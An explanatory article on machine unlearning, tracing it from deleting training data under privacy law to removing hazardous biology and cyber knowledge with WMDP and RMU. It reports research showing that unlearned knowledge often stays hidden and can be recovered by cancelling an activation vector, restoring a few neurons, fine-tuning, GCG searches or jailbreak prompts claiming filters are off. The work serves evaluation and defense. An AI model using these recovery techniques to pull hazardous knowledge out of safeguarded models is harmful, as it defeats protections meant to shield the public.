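# Machine unlearning: from data deletion to removing hazardous knowledge

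## The original meaning: deleting the influence of training data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine learning model so that it no longer reflects something it learned. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015) for deleting the influence of chosen training data, such as a user's purchase history or files that an attacker had slipped in. AI safety researchers later used it for removing dangerous knowledge from language models. The most prominent example came in 2024 with WMDP, a test of such knowledge, and RMU, the unlearning method that accompanied it. The two kinds of unlearning share some techniques but have different standards for success, and the standard for deleting the influence of data is clearer.

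### What training leaves in a model

A model of this kind is a large formula that turns an input, such as an email, into an output, such as the label "spam". Training sets the numbers inside the formula, which are called weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual training procedure for neural networks, which include today's language models. The computer starts with random weights. It computes the model's output for an example from the training data and measures how far that output is from the right answer. Then it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next example. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is the next word. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data, for instance to turn a general text predictor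 into a customer service assistant.

A trained model runs without its training data, so deleting a customer's record from a company's database doesn't change the weights that the record helped to set. Engineers can't simply find the record in the weights and erase it, because it isn't stored in any one place. Yet models can reproduce personal data, sometimes word for word, as Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) note in *Models in the dark*, their survey of erasure in machine learning.

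Cao and Yang called everything that a system derives from a piece of data its "lineage". A film site, for example, turns ratings into a table of which films resemble each other, then uses the table to guess what somebody will enjoy next. They wrote that search engines and similar services would already delete a user's raw data on request, but ignored its lineage.

Privacy was one of three reasons they gave for removing the influence of training data. They cite an attack on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, in which researchers used similarities between books and changes in each user's recommendations to work out six purchases per user, with 90% accuracy, for over a million users. The second reason was security. Spam filters and malware detectors learn from samples that attackers can pollute, and in one experiment researchers planted ordinary words in emails sent to a spam trap until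 the filter classified 60% of legitimate mail as spam. Deleting the planted emails afterwards does not repair the filter. The third reason was usability. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the lab member kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search. The polluted spam filter is the closest of these examples to what safety researchers later had in mind, because the problem is that a model has learned something harmful, not that anyone's rights are at stake.

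### Forgetting by subtraction

The obvious way to remove a record's lineage is to delete the record and retrain from scratch. This works, and Cao and Yang compared faster methods against it on two measures, completeness and timeliness. Completeness is the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system and a retrained one give the same prediction, so mistakes don't lower the score if both systems make the same ones. Timeliness is how much faster unlearning is than retraining.

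Their method applies to learning algorithms that need only a few totals, not the individual examples. Each total G is the sum of some simple function g over all the training examples. The system saves these totals with the model. To forget an example x, it subtracts g(x) from each total G and repeats the last step of learning. The new totals are the same as those computed from the remaining examples, so the result is the same model that retraining would have produced.

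A simple spam filter called a "naive Bayes" classifier can delete an email's influence without rereading the rest of its training data. The filter judges an email by how often its words have appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail. Suppose the training data holds 40 spam emails and 10 of them contain the word "lottery". The filter estimates the word's frequency in spam as 10/40. To delete one of those 10 emails, it lowers both counts by one and gets 9/39, the same result as recounting the remaining 39 spam emails. The estimates for words that were not in the deleted email change too. If such a word appeared in 20 spam emails, its estimate goes from 20/40 to 20/39.

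The pair tried the approach on four working systems.

| System | Task | Retraining | Unlearning | Completeness | Lines of code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | recommending items | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 100% | 302 |
| Zozzle | detecting malicious JavaScript | 1 day 2 h | 0.99 s | 100% | 21 |
| Social network spam filter | detecting spam posts | 30 min | 0.02 s | 99.4% | 33 |
| PJScan | detecting malicious PDFs | 0.157 s | 0.156 s | 100% | 30 |

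For Zozzle, unlearning was about 95,000 times faster than retraining. For PJScan it was no faster, because the data set held just 65 files and starting and stopping the program took up most of the time. Each system needed changes to less than 1% of its code. Cao and Yang note that retraining may be the better choice when the data to forget makes up a large part of the whole.

### Why neural networks resist

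Large neural networks do not reduce to a few totals. Each training step follows a rule of this form, where the gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest:

new weights = old weights − (small constant) × gradient(old weights, example)

After a million training steps, a model's final weights equal its starting weights minus a million corrections. Subtracting one example's correction from the final weights does not remove that example's influence. Each correction is computed from a gradient that depends on the current weights, and therefore on every earlier example. If the example at step 100 had been missing, every correction from step 101 onwards would have been different.

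For algorithms that learn in repeated steps, Cao and Yang proposed removing the example's contribution and resuming training from the old end point until it converged again. PJScan needed 2.4 rounds on average this way, compared with 42 from scratch. The deletion is complete if training can converge to only one result, or if the resumed state could have been a legitimate starting point. Cao and Yang expected exceptions to be rare. Bourtoule and colleagues were less hopeful about deep networks, because the drift away from a properly retrained model has a known bound only where learning takes few steps. They also point out that two training runs on identical data give different networks, because training draws its examples in random order and many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well.

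SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training) organizes training in advance to make deletion easier. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, and the models vote on each prediction. Each record is in only one shard, so when it is deleted, only that shard's model has to be retrained. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. To delete a record, the developer goes back to the last copy saved before that record was added and retrains from there without it.

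With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from SVHN, a set of house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data to learn from. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the accuracy drop to about 2 points. The gain from sharding also disappears once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards. SISA doesn't help the owner of a network already trained in the ordinary way.

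### Exact and approximate unlearning

SISA is a method of exact unlearning, meaning that its result matches a model retrained without the deleted data. Because training is random and can produce different weights each time, Bourtoule and colleagues define a match in terms of probabilities. Training on a record and then unlearning it must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the record.

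Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model and aims only to resemble such retraining. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), credit the relaxation to a 2019 paper by Ginart and colleagues and give a version of their own. Take any set of possible models. Let P be the chance that unlearning ends in that set, and Q the chance that it does so when the deleted data was never there and the procedure has nothing to remove. The definition requires

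P ≤ e^ε × Q + δ

and the same with P and Q exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two chances are equal. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, neither can exceed the other by more than about 10.5%, which leaves an observer little to go on in telling whether the data was ever there.

For convex problems, in which the error forms a single bowl with one lowest level, Sekhari and colleagues proved that an algorithm meeting the looser standard can delete on the order of n/d^¼ examples and still predict well, where n is the number of examples and d the number of weights. A method that relied only on differential privacy, a general privacy technique, and ignored which examples had to go would manage about n/d^½. With a million examples and ten thousand weights, and leaving constants aside, the first method could delete 100,000 examples and the second 10,000.

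Training a large neural network is not a convex problem, and most approximate methods for these networks carry no such guarantee. Developers usually fine-tune the model further, raising its error on a forget set, the texts whose content they want to remove, while holding it steady on a retain set, the texts on which the model should stay unchanged. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that approximate methods may leave residual effects and that there is no standard way to check for them. They also report that, after either exact or approximate unlearning, someone who could query the model before and after the deletion can sometimes reconstruct the deleted data from the difference.

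### What the right to erasure asks

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from European law. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people require an organisation to delete their personal data "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), lists six grounds for a request, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions to the right, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims. Organisations normally have one month to respond. They have trouble even with ordinary deletion. In 2025, 32 authorities looked into how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about the deletion of personal data in backups.

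It was less clear whether the right applies to a model's weights. In a December 2024 opinion, the board held that information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, which brings many models under the regulation. The opinion also named unlearning techniques among the measures a developer could take, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*.

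France's regulator, the CNIL, has given the most practical guidance. It announced recommendations in February 2025, in *AI and GDPR*. Its guidance page of January 2026, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, applies the right of erasure to any model that is not anonymous, which generally includes large language models. The CNIL considers retraining the most effective response and suggests that developers retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it recommends output filters, which catch personal data in a model's answers without changing its weights. Developers can sometimes refuse a request because of cost. They may in principle turn down a public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model, but an insurance model that reveals the settlement of somebody's claim calls for a remedy. The regulator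 adds that if unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

Some legal scholars quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues reject the argument from cost. They hold that Article 17 entitles people to demand full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has ordered one company to delete models and algorithms along with the user data behind them. Sekhari and colleagues call the case a potential landmark.

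The EDPB returned to the subject in July 2026 with draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, open for comment until 30 October. The draft states that, with current techniques, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. In discussing especially sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, it says that unlearning algorithms may replace filters or retraining if they can one day guarantee deletion. Eleven years after Cao and Yang's paper, European regulators therefore still treat unlearning of large models as a future possibility. For now, they accept that a developer may suppress an answer without removing the underlying data from the model.

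### From records to subjects

Despite these difficulties, a deletion request has the advantage of identifying the specific records to remove. A model retrained without those records, however expensive to produce, is a well-defined standard to compare the result against.

No such list exists for a hazardous subject. What a language model has learned about making a virus more dangerous comes from textbooks, journal articles, lecture notes and forum posts. Most were written for harmless purposes, and many are useful for medicine. Removing any one of them changes very little. The knowledge doesn't have to appear in any single text either, because models can also infer things that aren't stated in their training data. Graßhoff and colleagues give this as a reason to examine the model itself and not just its data. The EDPB counts such inference among the risks to privacy, since a model may combine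 data about one person with data about others.

After the spam filter unlearned one email, its estimate for "lottery" fell from 25% to about 23%. The unlearning was complete by Cao and Yang's standard, but the filter still associated the word with spam because nine other training emails supported the association. That result is enough for someone who wanted their email deleted, but not for someone who wanted the filter to lose the association altogether.

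## Removing hazardous knowledge: the WMDP benchmark and the RMU method

Developers usually keep a language model from giving dangerous help by fine-tuning it to refuse. This training changes how the model responds to certain requests, but it leaves what the model learned about viruses or hacking in the weights. Users can often extract that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass the refusal. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through an API, an online interface that doesn't expose the weights, and this fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

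In *The WMDP Benchmark* (March 2024), Li, Pan and colleagues proposed removing hazardous knowledge from models. They argued that a jailbroken model can't give a useful answer if it lacks the knowledge. Developers can also apply unlearning to a finished model, whereas filtering hazardous texts out of the training data requires training a new one.

No list of records covers a whole hazardous subject, so Li and colleagues wanted a method that could use a limited sample of hazardous texts to remove a model's knowledge of the entire subject. They also needed a way to test whether the method had worked.

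### A public test of dangerous knowledge

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a test of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Governments and AI companies already had tests of hazardous knowledge, but these were private and covered only a few routes to misuse. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI brought together academics and technical consultants to write a public one.

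Because a public test can't contain the dangerous knowledge it is meant to detect, WMDP uses proxy questions about facts that are close to that knowledge, correlate with it or form a small part of it. In one sample question, the model must identify which of four mutations often arises when poliovirus adapts to growing in cell cultures. Many of the cyber questions are about common hacking tools such as Metasploit, and the chemistry questions cover topics from obtaining ingredients to avoiding detection.

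Specialists flagged any question they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. This removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check the public set. They tested two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and each had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. The public score therefore seems a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge in biology. The check did not cover cybersecurity.

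One objection to this approach is that would-be attackers lack materials and equipment more than facts. Li and colleagues replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may reduce those obstacles, and that some knowledge helps people get around them. They conceded that a model can pick the right option because it memorized a sentence, and that many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in its training data. They also conceded that multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would be useful to somebody during a long project. A low score could therefore create a false sense of safety.

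*The WMDP Benchmark* measures knowledge of chemistry but does not try to remove it, because the researchers were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. The model predicts the next token from the final list. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces corrupted activations at one chosen layer, while other text produces the same activations as before.

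The method needs a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. They had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much practical detail about hacking it contained, and kept those that scored 9 or more. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

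Training then tries to make two quantities, called losses, as small as possible. The first is the forget loss:

forget loss = average of ‖h_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

Here h_updated(t) is the list of activations that the model being changed produces at the chosen layer for token t. The vector u is a list of random numbers of the same length, which the developer draws before training and then keeps fixed. The number c sets how large the target is. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two lists.

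Suppose a layer had only two activations, and for some token they were (1, 2). If u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, the target is (6, 8). The differences are 5 and 6, so the squared distance is 25 + 36 = 61. Training reduces this distance, moving the activations towards a point unrelated to the text.

The second quantity is the retain loss:

retain loss = average of ‖h_updated(t) − h_frozen(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

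In this formula h_frozen(t) stands for the activations that an untouched copy of the original model produces for the same token. If the original gives (1, 2) and the changed model gives (1.1, 2), the squared distance is 0.01. The total that training minimizes is

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

where α sets how much weight the retain loss carries. With α at 100, the small drift in the example would add 1 to the total.

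Training changes the weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. This saves memory and makes the method practical for larger models.

Older methods mostly raised the model's error on the forget set. Error can rise without limit, so training can keep damaging the model long after it has stopped predicting the hazardous text. RMU's forget loss has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the activations match the target. At that point every hazardous token would produce the same activations at the chosen layer, so the later layers would receive the same input for all of them. However, the later layers keep their original weights, including whatever those weights encode about hazardous subjects.

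### The earlier version, CUT

The first release of WMDP, in March 2024, had 4,157 questions and came with a different method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). The version that Li and colleagues published at the ICML conference in July has 3,668 questions and uses RMU. Descriptions that mention 4,157 questions or CUT refer to the first release.

CUT was an attempt to give the model a beginner's level of knowledge. The researchers gave the original model the prompts "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and did the same with other keywords. They subtracted the activations for the expert prompt from those for the novice prompt, which gave a direction that was supposed to represent not knowing the subject. On hazardous text, the target was the original activations plus a large step in that direction:

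CUT's target = h_frozen(t) + c × (h_novice − h_expert)

CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% on the questions used at the time. LLMU, an older method that raises the model's error on the forget set, did much worse. It lowered the biology score only to 59.5%, reduced the general knowledge score from 58.5% to 45.2%, and left the model unable to hold a conversation.

RMU replaced the novice direction with a random one and dropped the original activations from the target. It worked about as well, which suggests that the contrast between novice and expert had contributed little. Pushing the activations far from their usual values seems to be enough, even in a direction unrelated to ignorance.

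### The results in 2024

Li and colleagues ran their main comparison on Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that was then among the best open models of its size. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on all three tests, so the last column shows only accuracy above that level.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
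|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 84% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 83% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 3% |

In biology, RMU lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%. That is a drop of 32.5 points out of a possible 38.7, since random guessing would score 25%. RMU removed most of the hazardous knowledge that the test could detect and lowered the overall MMLU score only slightly.

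RMU never trained on the biology test questions, but its forget set included the papers the question writers had worked from. The biology result therefore shows that RMU can suppress what is in a given set of papers, but it is weaker evidence that the method removes the rest of the subject.

The researchers also ran two checks for knowledge that the unlearned models might still hold without showing it. First, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right answer from a model's activations. After training on half of the questions, the probes did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. For the second check, they ran GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added to a prompt. GCG drew answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The researchers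 tested GCG on just one prompt for biology and one for cybersecurity.

### Harmless knowledge lost along the way

An average over dozens of subjects can hide a large loss in one or two. CUT had lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing, while its college biology score barely changed. RMU had the same problem, removing knowledge of introductory virology and computer security along with the hazardous material.

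Li and colleagues blamed the retain set. General Wikipedia articles contain little that would help the model separate ordinary virology from dangerous virology during training. They had also collected retain sets closer to the hazardous topics, made up of ordinary biology papers and general computing texts, but unlearning worked less well with these because the model tended to relearn the hazardous knowledge.

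RMU did similar damage when used on harmless subjects. When Zephyr-7B unlearned international and professional law, its score on those topics fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but its score on jurisprudence, which the researchers had hoped to preserve, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning economics did less damage to related knowledge. The score on the targeted topics dropped from 60.2% to 27.3%, while econometrics lost only about 4 points.

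The damage in virology shows up because MMLU has a section on it. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for losses that standard tests don't cover. They defined a "knowledge hole" as a valid question that the original model answers well, that the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set.

They took keywords from 200 texts in the biology forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. After filtering, 105 questions remained. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 7.8 for the original Zephyr-7B and 4.5 for the RMU version. The lowest grade, which usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish, went to 45.7% of the RMU version's answers and none of the original model's.

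This probably undercounts the harmless knowledge lost, because the filter removed every question that a text in the forget set could answer, even a harmless one about what COVID-19 is. PubMed papers contain a lot of ordinary biology, and about nine in ten of the original 1,000 questions were either removed for this reason or found invalid.

Ko and colleagues then used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make a second language model write questions that the unlearned model would fail. The unlearned model's answers to 98.7% of the final 75 questions got the lowest grade. The researchers kept only questions that had already made the model fail, so this figure doesn't measure how often it would fail in everyday use. It does show that such questions exist and that the usual tests miss them. The RMU version could not give a coherent answer when asked how virology relates to fields such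 as medicine and biochemistry. Yet its MMLU score was only about a point lower than the original's, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell only from 7.26 to 6.96 out of 10.

The same team found a similar problem with three other methods, which train on the model's outputs. It tested them on a different model, with a forget set of 50 texts about subjects such as drugs and weapons. Between 32% and 75% of the answers to harmless questions related to those texts got the lowest grade.

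The holes were hard to repair. The team took a model that had unlearned through LLMU and fine-tuned it on the questions it had failed. Its answers improved, but it resumed giving harmful answers in 10% or 90% of cases, depending on the training objective. Next they added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the start. The harmful answers did not return, but in each of three rounds a new search found new holes.

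*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives preliminary evidence, mostly from text prompts, of similar losses in models that handle images as well as text. It also raises the possibility that unlearning pictures of weapons could impair the recognition of tools or sports equipment.

### A defense for closed models

Unlearning can also hurt people who defend against attacks. Security staff need to know how break-ins work, and vaccine researchers need virology. Li and colleagues proposed structured access, in which the developer would release the unlearned model to the public and let approved users like these query the original through an API. The developer would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend, much as banks do.

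They thought unlearning suited biology better than cybersecurity, where most knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. In biology, some knowledge, such as the history of weapons programs, is mainly useful for attack, so a model can lose it without becoming much worse at helping to develop countermeasures.

Structured access only works if the developer keeps the weights private, and Li and colleagues assumed this in the rest of their proposal too. They had in mind a closed model that outsiders can query, and perhaps fine-tune, only through the developer's API. The developer can then remove hazardous knowledge before deploying any version.

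The developer of an open-weight model cannot control how it is modified after release, because anyone can download and change the weights. In one experiment, the researchers unlearned cybersecurity knowledge in Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B. They then fine-tuned it on computing texts until its error stopped falling, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They wrote that anyone with the weights could trivially restore the unlearned information, and left the problem to future work.

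Li and colleagues also became less certain that the knowledge had been removed in the first place. In its March 2024 launch post, the Center for AI Safety had promised that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether", and in the early version of the paper, Li and colleagues took the failure of the probes as a sign that CUT did more than hide information. By May, they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

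The gibberish is a reason to take that possibility seriously. A model that had never learned virology would more likely give fluent wrong answers, as language models often do on subjects they know little about. Gibberish suggests that something is disrupting the model's computation. A research note from later in 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, traced much of RMU's effect to a large random vector that the altered layers add to the activations on hazardous prompts.

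## Testing whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A model that fails WMDP after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may be hidden, meaning it is still in the weights but no longer shows up in ordinary tests. The difference matters because a jailbreak or further fine-tuning can bring hidden knowledge back.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave removal an exact definition. They used the World Health Organization, founded in 1948, as an example. Imagine that the founding year had been 1949, and that a second model had learned that date instead. If unlearning removes the date, both models should end up with the same weights, apart from the random variation that training always produces. In symbols:

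I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Y is the right answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If the mutual information is zero, nobody can work out the year from the weights, however they examine them. The definition only suits facts that are practically impossible to guess, because a model that has lost the exact date could still infer from general knowledge that the organization is not a million years old.

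Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so researchers search for the knowledge instead. Finding it shows that unlearning did not remove it, but a failed search is inconclusive because a better one might succeed.

### Looking inside the model

In the 2024 research note that traced much of RMU's effect to a large random vector, researchers also cancelled that vector in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The model then answered hazardous prompts in normal sentences again. It regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions. If the same percentages applied to the scores that Li and colleagues reported, accuracy would rise from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity.

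Much of the unlearning was therefore shallow. The researchers described the remaining loss as deep, but their repair may have failed to restore some knowledge that was still present. Each layer contains many neurons, small units that add to the activations when they respond to patterns in the text. The researchers hypothesized that RMU caused the loss by turning neurons that once contributed knowledge of biology into sources of noise, so that their old contribution was lost. Preliminary checks were inconclusive, and the investigation took only a few days.

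The noise may also explain why the probes in the WMDP paper found so little, since probes read the activations that RMU disrupts. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge, so a failed probe is weak evidence about what the weights still contain.

One of the WMDP researchers replied to the note by saying that their paper had concentrated on closed models. Customers who reach a model only through an API can't edit its activations, so the reply is a reasonable defense of RMU as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The same researcher wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or would be better described as "circuit breaking", a name for methods that interrupt harmful output. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they worry that developers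 tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach because nobody can try every jailbreak.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published a broader inspection, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, on Anthropic's research blog. They compared the neurons of publicly available models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material with those of the original models. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

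The detailed figures come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). On the ordinary test, in which a model chooses a letter from A to D, some of the 23 unlearned models scored little better than guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

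A random ranking would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time. The wording of the options might also give some answers away, so the ideal comparison would be a model that had never learned about cybersecurity. Still, the result shows that a model can score low because it fails to choose the right letter, even when it continues to favor the right answer.

The study found two main kinds of hiding. One resembles a backdoor, a response planted during training that a particular kind of input triggers. In these models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption of the internal computation. RMU's random vector fits this description. According to 凤凰网, the methods that look most successful on the ordinary test belong to this group. In models unlearned with CUT, RMU's predecessor, or with a method called K-FADE, the right answer ranked first in only 32% to 47% of cases. Cancelling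 a single direction in the activations raised the share to between 72% and 84%. A model can therefore do badly on the ranking test too and still hold many of the answers.

In the other kind of hiding, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers but is suppressed just before the model responds. The study found this pattern in gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set, in two refinements of it, NPO and SimNPO, and in TAR, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning. These methods strengthened neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50, and by a factor of hundreds with TAR.

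In several of the models, which each had roughly 460,000 neurons, the researchers returned only a few dozen neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. If unlearning had erased those answers throughout the network, such a small change should not have restored them.

A companion study by Anthropic researchers suggests what removing a fact might look like. When they interfered with the neurons that help a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model still answered coherently but named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, deletion involved changing between 44 and 273 neurons.

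Some of those neurons may have other uses. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B pushes the output towards "John" both for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Disabling it to remove knowledge of hacking could also damage knowledge of the Bible. This may be one reason for the loss of harmless knowledge that Ko and colleagues found.

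### Retraining the model

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model to see whether the knowledge returns faster than the model could learn it from scratch. A quick return suggests that the weights still held it. But fine-tuning also teaches the model, so some of the recovery that Li and colleagues saw in Mistral-7B may have come from the computing texts they trained it on.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that some relearning tests give the model so much new information that they teach it the answers again, which can make successful unlearning look like a failure. The speed of relearning is also hard to interpret. If a score recovers after 100 training steps, a tester still needs to know how many steps a model without the knowledge would have taken.

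Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid teaching the model the answers. After making a model unlearn a set of facts, they split the facts at random into two groups, fine-tuned the model on the first group, and tested it on the second. The facts were meant to be independent, so that learning some would not help the model work out the others. For example, the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one.

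If unlearning has removed both groups, fine-tuning on the first should leave accuracy on the second at about the level of guessing. If unlearning has only taught the model not to give such answers, fine-tuning on the first group may undo that general tendency and bring back the second group too. The fine-tuning texts don't contain the second group's answers, so those answers must come from the weights.

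The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three collections of facts that the model had learned in its original training. One contained twentieth-century events and their dates, another came from MMLU, and the third was a version of WMDP from which Deeb and Roger had removed questions that relied on the same information. Each test used 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for evaluation. The unlearning texts were ordinary prose, but the fine-tuning and evaluation used multiple-choice questions.

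They compared RMU with two other methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. The other method trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger first considered versions of all three that had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

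Both accuracies are measured on the second group of facts. The original model gets the same fine-tuning because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise any model's score, even if it had forgotten nothing. For all three methods and all three collections, the recovery rate was at least 88%.

The recovery rate doesn't fall to zero when the knowledge is gone. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one scores 72%, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. A model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed among four options would still score about 25%, which gives a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% is far above what guessing could produce.

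In one series of experiments on historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought the dates back. They also fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy.

The argument depends on the facts being independent, and the best control is a model that never learned them. If training that model on the first group of facts also improves its accuracy on the second, the training is teaching answers rather than uncovering them. Deeb and Roger ran this control on a fourth dataset, which paired random names with random birth years. After fine-tuning on the first group, a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the second, slightly above guessing.

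There was no equivalent control for the real facts, because Llama 3 had already learned them. A proper control would require a second model trained without any data on the subject. Deeb and Roger had to rely on their choice of facts and removal of overlapping questions. Some shared information may remain in the WMDP and MMLU collections, although it would have to be substantial to account for a recovery of 88%.

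The researchers also used birthdays to check that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the dates while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the dates stayed the same. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the chosen birthdays to 35%. Fine-tuning on some of those birthdays then raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

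The results were different when Deeb and Roger first taught the model the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning and then applied the three methods. The knowledge still returned after RMU, but after the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Facts learned in a short period of extra training may be easier to remove than those from the model's original training. Deeb and Roger warn that tests built on newly taught facts may therefore overstate how well unlearning works, though they tested only one set of such facts.

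A low recovery rate would not prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing some facts might not expose the others. The design also can't test whether a skill such as programming has been removed, because a skill doesn't divide into facts that reveal nothing about each other.

### Changing the questions

Testers can also change only the prompt, which is the closest test to what an ordinary user could do with a closed model. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people used handwritten jailbreaks to get harmful information out of RMU models that had resisted many automated attacks. The failure of the automated search in the WMDP paper was therefore a poor guide to what a persistent person could do.

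In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, examined the problem by fine-tuning a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the biographies of 200 fictional authors. They then tried to make it unlearn two of them. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented the study to a wider audience at the end of November.

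Forget Quality, the standard score for this task, measures how closely the unlearned model's behavior resembles that of a model that never saw the two biographies. A score near 1 means a close match. For the adversarial test, another language model wrote prompts in eight styles and revised those that failed. The prompts included claims that the model's filters were off, requests to play a role, and multiple-choice versions of the question. A third model scored how much of the right answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak.

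| Method | Forget Quality | Leaks, all eight styles | Leaks, direct requests | Leaks, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
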